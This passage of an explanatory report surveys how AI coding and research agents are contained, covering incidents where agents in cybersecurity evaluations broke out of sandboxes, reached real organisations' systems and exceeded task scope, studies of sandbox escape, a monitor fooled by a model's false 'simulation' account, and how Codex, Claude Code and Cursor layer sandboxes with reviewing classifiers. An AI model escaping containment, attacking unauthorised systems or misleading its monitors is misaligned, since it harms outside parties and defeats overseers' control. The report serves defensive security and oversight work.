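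OpenAI concludes that its production safeguards would have detected that the incident was unsafe. The tests support that claim, but they are much weaker evidence that the safeguards would have prevented the incident.

### Networks that nobody had closed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude gained access to the real systems of outside organisations.

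In the evaluations, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and the partner that built the evaluations had misunderstood each other, and the network was open, so Claude reached the internet without having to bypass any isolation.

At OpenAI, agents defeated a boundary, while at Anthropic the boundary was never in place. Failures like OpenAI's become more likely as agents get better at finding flaws, and the remedy is stronger isolation with more layers. An agent needs no skill at escaping when the boundary is missing, and someone could have found the fault at Anthropic by checking whether the machine could reach the internet before the evaluation began. Capability still affects the damage, because a weaker agent with the same connection would have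 been less able to break into anything.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a third case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for an evaluation. The model went beyond the evaluation's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

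| Evaluation | Intended network access | How the agents got outside the intended scope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Limited, with no open internet access for these tasks | They defeated the isolation |
| Anthropic | None | They used a connection left open by mistake |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open internet | They used permitted access for actions beyond the task |

All three evaluations ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's six runs can't be used to calculate a rate of misconduct on an open network, because the total of 141,006 includes runs that may not have had a connection. At the institute, where the runs definitely had a connection, the rate was 21%, though the tasks were different.

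In September, Anthropic corrected its July account. The first search had missed some transcripts in which the agent had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

### Anthropic's change of mind about its models

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. Claude had repeatedly written that the systems it was attacking were part of a simulation, and Anthropic largely accepted this. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards explanations that let them continue, and that the models pursued their tasks recklessly.

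Part of the evidence came from resampling, in which Anthropic restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, changed some of the information it had received, and compared what it did next. Mythos 5 continued its attack even when the changes made it less plausible that this was a simulation, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

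The July account had offered some hope that more advanced models would behave better. The newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped by itself once it identified its target as real. But when Anthropic resampled that run, the model usually continued, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Later models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Both newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

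### Reviewers that read the agent's reasoning

Anthropic also tested several reviewers on the three main incidents. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two. Three cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but these were difficult for a check on authorisation because Claude had been told to break into a system but not which systems were in scope, so the attacks were at least related to its task. The cybersecurity classifiers could flag the hacking itself, whether or not it was authorised.

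Another monitor reviewed the models' reasoning after the runs had ended. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements about a simulation led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. Auto mode's designers had removed the agent's messages from their classifier's input to avoid this kind of influence.

OpenAI reports a more favourable result for the reasoning monitor it now uses, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In related attempts to deceive automated graders, OpenAI's models had described the deception openly in their reasoning, which a monitor can use as evidence. Mythos 5 instead gave a false account of its situation, and the monitor accepted it as true.

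A stronger reviewer might be harder to persuade, but neither company's replay tested whether reviewers improve faster than agents' explanations do. To test that, researchers would need to run several generations of agents against several generations of reviewers and let the agents respond to each refusal. They would also need to vary whether the reviewer could read the agent's reasoning, because access to it helped in one company's case and misled the monitor in the other's.

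### More layers and earlier intervention

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on one layer of defence in these evaluations, the configuration of the environment. It has since moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity evaluations to stronger isolation and added a classifier to detect escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In tests on the earlier incidents, the new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but Anthropic had built them with those incidents in mind.

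Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. They should first have the model try to escape under close supervision and without internet access. They should also check that each task has a solution, since an agent given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the sandbox.

The instructions have to change as well. Anthropic recommends telling an agent "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone has misconfigured the network, the first instruction still sets a clear limit, but the second is false, and an agent may take a working connection as a sign that the internet it has reached isn't real.

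OpenAI has concentrated on independent layers of restriction. Its high-risk research agents must now run their code in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and a separate set in the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services these agents can still reach.

Layering restrictions works only if the layers are independent. Suppose each of two layers fails in 1% of attempts. If the failures are unrelated, both fail in 0.01% of attempts. If both layers rely on the same program and an agent finds a flaw in it, the second layer adds no protection. Capable agents make the combined failure rate harder to estimate because they can look for a weakness that the layers share.

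OpenAI's expanded reasoning monitor works more slowly than Anthropic's blocking classifier. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert is serious, staff must pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This is much stricter than in June, when staff could let an evaluation continue after an alert. But an agent could still do a lot in an hour, and OpenAI is building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

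Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had solved the problem by the autumn. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) notes that OpenAI paused some training of its latest internal model in September after an agent contacted an outside chatbot. Anthropic cut its internal evaluations off from the internet because it couldn't yet trust its security and monitoring to catch such behaviour reliably, according to *Anthropic finally admitted the obvious* (claudenews, 2026), a commentary on a report in The Verge. If that account is right, Anthropic chose a simpler and stricter boundary over relying on a reviewer, which made its tests somewhat less realistic.

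### What agents do when a sandbox has a flaw

Anthropic has also measured how often agents use a flaw when they find one. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Each sandbox had something useful outside it, such as a file or a credential that would make the task easier. The models ran without their production safeguards, and nothing in the task gave them permission to leave the sandbox. The test used 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026).

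Recent models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of scenarios. They did so 68% to 96% less often when Anthropic described the sandbox and listed six rules, including one to stop and report if the task needed something the agent didn't have. Removing deadlines and warnings about failure changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over the machine, or instructions to search thoroughly, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models.

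Anthropic also gave the models a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, which reduced the rate by 7 to 33 points. With the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode together, models reached outside the sandbox in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios.

Siren can't support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules do more than any technical barrier, because Anthropic deliberately weakened all the barriers in the test. The rules reduced how often an agent tried to get out, but whether an attempt succeeds depends on a working sandbox. At a rate of 3.7%, an agent would still reach outside about 37 times in 1,000 such scenarios. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the test, includes Anthropic's warnings that the results aren't real-world rates and that the measures can't replace configuring and repairing the sandbox properly.

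Siren also distinguishes between reaching outside and misusing what the agent finds there, where misuse means use that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. Faisal puts the misuse rate at 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models, including Mythos 5.2. A second test, with more than 1,800 scenarios, showed a similar drop. Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

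Newer models may be better at finding gaps in their restrictions, but they aren't necessarily more willing to misuse them. Anthropic's researchers think training on boundaries may have helped its models improve, but other causes remain unclear, so the improvement may not continue in the next model.

An experiment that Anthropic described in August shows how training can have the opposite effect. Anthropic further trained one of its larger models on 80 flawed tasks that it could solve by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to complete its tasks. Before this training, the model misbehaved less.

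## How do products combine these restrictions, and which should come first?

Codex, Claude Code and Cursor each combine fixed limits with a model that reviews actions. They differ in which actions reach the model and in how easily the model can lift a fixed limit.

### The order of checks

Codex applies its sandbox first. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands can write to the project folder and temporary folders but have no network access. Anything that works within these limits runs without review. To run an action outside the sandbox, the agent makes a boundary request. The user answers these requests, but when Auto-review is on, a reviewing model answers most of them. The reviewer can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions that the policy allows. A high-risk action also needs enough authorisation from the user, and the policy refuses every critical-risk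 action.

Claude Code's auto mode applies the user's rules first. It then allows most read-only actions and project edits and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. Because the sandbox is off by default, an approved command normally runs with the user's access. With the sandbox on, according to Anthropic, Claude lists the hosts a command needs. The classifier checks the command and the list together, and the sandbox allows access to those hosts for that command only.

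Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes a third order. Calls on the user's allowlist run immediately. Shell commands that can work inside the sandbox run there, and the classifier reviews all other calls. If a restriction makes a sandboxed command fail, the agent can try to rerun it outside the sandbox, and the classifier reviews the rerun. The classifier uses small models, currently Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with Claude Haiku as a fallback. That probably saves time and money, but Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models make better reviewers.

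Mandl and colleagues compared several coding agents in October 2026 and distinguished interception, which checks individual actions, from isolation, which limits what a longer stretch of work can reach. Claude Code relies mainly on interception, while Codex and Cursor rely mainly on isolation. Some products also put an important check later, when changes are approved and merged. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, for example, works on a separate branch with restricted network access and can't approve or merge its own changes.

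### Four actions in three products

The table shows how each product handles four actions when its reviewing model is on, its other settings are at their defaults, and no user rule has already decided the outcome.

| Action | Codex | Claude Code | Cursor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit a project file | Sandbox only | Check on the file's location | No model review |
| Install a declared package | Sandbox blocks the download, reviewer decides | Classifier, with an exception for declared packages | Sandbox, which allows common package sites |
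| Send a file to an unfamiliar site | Sandbox blocks it, reviewer decides | Classifier | Sandbox blocks it, classifier reviews any rerun |
| Delete a shared cloud database | Sandbox blocks the connection, reviewer decides | Classifier | Usually the sandbox, then the classifier |

All three products let the agent edit project files without asking a model, except for files that could weaken the restrictions or run code later. Codex, for example, makes the folder that holds a project's git history read-only, so even committing a change would need a boundary request. Claude Code also checks edits later, when the agent tries to commit or push them. The classifier should block any edit that would cause an automated process to send secrets outside.

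Installing a declared package shows how much the order matters. Willison objected in March 2026 that auto mode's exception for declared packages offers no protection against a supply-chain attack, in which someone adds malicious code to software that a project already uses. He cited an attack on the LiteLLM package that morning. The user authorised the package, so a classifier that judges authorisation is unlikely to block it.

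Codex and Cursor would probably install the package too, but the malicious code would have different access in each product. In Cursor, it would run inside the sandbox, where it couldn't change files outside the project or contact an unlisted site. In Codex, it could run outside the sandbox if the reviewer approved the command. In Claude Code, it would have the user's full access unless the sandbox was on.

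Codex's cloud version installs packages with network access, then removes secrets and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts. Removing the secrets protects them from the agent, but a malicious package could still read them during installation.

In all three products, a model may decide whether to let the agent send a file to an unfamiliar site. If the file contains sensitive data, Claude Code's hard block on sending such data outside applies, and OpenAI designed Codex's reviewer to refuse the transfer if the destination is untrusted.

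Claude Code's classifier should block the database deletion unless Claude created the database in that session or the user named it. Codex would need the reviewer's approval to connect to the database. If the agent used a connected app instead of a command, Codex would require approval for any action the app labels as destructive. With Auto-review on, a model can give that approval.

How Cursor handles this case depends on where the database is. Its built-in list of allowed network destinations includes some cloud services and code-hosting sites as well as package sites, so a command that reached the database through a listed service could run in the sandbox without going to the classifier. Cursor also stops the agent from deleting files automatically, but that protection probably doesn't cover a remote database.

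### OpenAI's own configuration

A company can make the defaults stricter for all its staff. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the settings OpenAI uses internally. Administrators write requirements that users can't override. One requirement lets users choose between a read-only sandbox and one that can write to project folders, but doesn't let them turn the sandbox off. This removes Full Access mode, which Codex users frustrated by prompts had been choosing to avoid them.

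OpenAI's published network settings let Codex contact OpenAI's own domains and Microsoft's login service, block the text-sharing site Pastebin, and require approval for unfamiliar domains. Web searches use only OpenAI's stored index, so the agent is less likely to read text that an attacker has just put on a live page.

A separate set of rules lets certain commands run outside the sandbox without approval. For instance, Codex can list and read proposed code changes on GitHub. It can also inspect a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs a company's programs, but the published rules don't let it delete anything there without approval. These rules are far narrower than one that a sizable minority of OpenAI's users had written, which allowed every Python command. OpenAI doesn't say whether the requirements stop employees from adding such a rule again.

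Other settings reduce interruptions. Auto-review handles eligible boundary requests, and the sandbox lets the agent write to the whole folder where a developer keeps their projects. An agent working on one project could therefore damage the others without making a boundary request. Requests to the approved domains also go through automatically, so a harmful one might never reach Auto-review.

OpenAI keeps logs of users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and network decisions. When security software raises an alert about Codex, an AI system reads these logs to work out what the user asked for and passes its analysis to the security team. This helps staff distinguish a mistake from an attack, though the action may already have finished. The configuration covered OpenAI's everyday use of Codex, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face two months later were running in research evaluations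 without Auto-review.

Claude Code and Cursor also let administrators set limits, but users can override some of them. Claude Code applies an administrator's rule blocking a command before it runs the classifier, and users can't override that rule. An administrator can also add a soft block to the classifier's instructions, but Anthropic warns that an individual developer's exception can override it. A company that wants to forbid an action completely therefore has to use a blocking rule. In Cursor, a team's instructions to the classifier replace those written by individual users or stored in a project.

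### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a hijacked agent makes 1,000 attempts to steal data. A network rule stops 95% of them, and a classifier reviews the 50 that get past it. The 95% is an invented figure. For the classifier, take the 5.7% miss rate that Anthropic measured on synthetic data theft. If the classifier does equally well on these 50 attempts, the number that succeed is:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.057 = 2.85, or about 3

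This assumes that the two checks make unrelated errors. In practice, attempts that get past the network rule probably use a permitted service, so they may also look legitimate to the classifier. If the classifier misses half of them, the number is much higher:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 25

The 50% is also invented. Anthropic's 5.7% is an average over all the attempts in its test, but the relevant rate covers only attempts that have already passed a network rule.

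Reversing the order wouldn't change either total, as long as the second check examines every attempt the first lets through. But the classifier would have to review 1,000 attempts instead of 50.

Codex and Cursor arrange the checks differently. A command that gets past the network rule can run without review, and the model instead reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox. In the worst case, the agent would ask to repeat all 950 blocked attempts outside it. If the reviewer missed 5.7% of those, it would approve about 54, and the total would be:

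50 + 950 × 0.057 ≈ 104

A network rule without exceptions would let only 50 through, but people would probably grant far more exceptions than the model. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. At that rate, they would approve about 821 of the 950.

| Arrangement | Assumption about the second check | Successful thefts in 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier reviews what the network rule lets through | Misses 5.7% of 50 | About 3 |
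| The same, with attempts that look legitimate | Misses 50% of 50 | 25 |
| Network rule with no exceptions | No second check | 50 |
| Model can grant exceptions | Approves 5.7% of 950 | About 104 |
| People can grant exceptions | Approve 86.4% of 950 | About 871 |

The last two rows are too pessimistic for Codex, which ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row. They also use error rates from tests of other products and commands. With the 0.7% miss rate that OpenAI reported for three kinds of prompt injection, the reviewer would approve only about 7 of the 950 attempts it examined, for a total of 57. The other 50 never reach the reviewer, so a better reviewer couldn't reduce the total below 50.

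To get the 3 in the first row, an operator would need a list of permitted network destinations that the model can't extend and a classifier that also reviews requests to those destinations. Claude Code with its sandbox on comes close, but its classifier can normally allow new hosts, so one wrong decision by the classifier can defeat both checks.

### The case for fixed limits

Willison wants coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections "in a deterministic way". He distrusts defences against prompt injection that rely on AI because the same attack may fail once and succeed the next time. An attacker can keep rewording a message until a model accepts it, but no wording will let the agent connect to a blocked host. Anthropic reports results that support him. On a test by Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt,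 but 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model.

Anthropic also argues for containing the agent first and influencing its behaviour second. Its main evidence is the deceived employee and the Cowork leak, in which a model had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic would use stronger isolation for users who are less able to judge what the agent is doing, as it did when it gave Cowork's office users a VM. Where containment isn't available, products have to rely more on classifiers, and Anthropic says it designed auto mode for this situation.

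Claude Code's default settings don't follow this advice. Anthropic describes auto mode as a layer inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one", but developers who keep the defaults get the classifier without the sandbox. Anthropic has a practical reason for this, since sandboxes need upkeep. For those developers, though, the classifier is the main barrier, and Willison's objection applies in full.

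### The case for judgement

OpenAI's position is closer to Willison's than it first appears, because Codex still runs most actions inside a fixed sandbox and relies on a model only for the exceptions. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Auto-review gives up determinism for expressivity. But they argue that the exceptions have to be decided somehow, and that tired users and overly broad rules often lead to bad decisions. They also want a separate model to decide, because the main agent's job is to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat a boundary as an obstacle.

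*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* supports part of this argument. Users can't list every permission an agent will need before it starts, so no scheme fixed in advance can be complete. That doesn't mean a model should be able to grant every missing permission. OpenAI advises users who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

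IntentCap accepts fixed checks but argues that permissions should follow the task. It considers a permission that lasts a whole session too broad, because the agent still holds it when it moves on to work that doesn't need it. Zheng and colleagues compared the single-action permissions from IntentCap and several alternatives with 24 hand-labelled ones. IntentCap matched the labels every time, and each alternative granted too much in some cases.

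AgentCap, the similar design by Suresh and Gao, also checks how permissions combine, and refuses a new one if it would form a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds in the session. For example, a policy could prevent an agent that has read private files from gaining permission to send messages. With each request, the agent must state a purpose that is on the list for that permission. AgentCap doesn't treat the stated purpose as evidence that the action is safe, because the model supplies it and an attacker may have misled the model.

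Both designs would have difficulty with a vague request such as "share this with the team", which doesn't give an exact destination.

### Where they really disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the sources address different threats. Willison was writing about prompt injection, in which an attacker looks for whatever a classifier misses. Anthropic tuned its classifier mainly to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes. Nobody is searching for weaknesses in those cases, so an imperfect classifier can still prevent much of the harm. A sandbox often can't, because the agent may do the harm through access it needs for the task, such as when it deletes the wrong branch on a server it has to use. IntentCap is strongest against a third problem, an authorised action sent to the wrong destination.

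People disagree about whether a model should be able to lift a fixed limit. On Willison's reasoning, a sandbox that a model can open is no longer fully deterministic. Cowork's original design avoided this problem by allowing no exceptions. OpenAI would answer that a sandbox without exceptions protects nobody once the user has turned it off. The right choice therefore depends partly on whether users can turn the sandbox off. OpenAI can use a strict sandbox for its employees because administrators have removed that option, whereas a person working alone can always choose a weaker mode.

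A similar dispute concerns defaults. In *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user objected that Cursor shouldn't preselect Auto-review for people who had chosen an allowlist. A Cursor employee replied that Auto-review was safer for most people on the allowlist setting, who approve every command without thinking. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers supports the employee's claim about typical users, but an unrequested switch could still weaken protection for a careful user.

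Mandl and colleagues suggest deciding the order for a particular action by asking whether its effects can be reversed and whether the result is easy to check. An agent can have wide freedom when both are true, but an action that is irreversible and hard to check needs human approval or shouldn't involve a language model. They haven't tested this guidance in practice, but it fits the four actions well. An edit to a project file is usually easy to inspect and undo, so it can go ahead inside a sandbox without a model's approval. A package can run code as soon as the agent installs it, so the installation should run inside the sandbox even if a classifier has approved it.

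Fixed limits should come first for actions that may be impossible to undo, such as sending a file to a stranger or deleting a database. The agent also shouldn't hold credentials that the task doesn't need. A classifier can then review how the agent uses its remaining access, but it shouldn't be able to release secrets or open a destination that an administrator has blocked. Otherwise, one mistake by the classifier would also bypass the fixed limit. If the task requires deleting a database, the user should name the database and approve the deletion.
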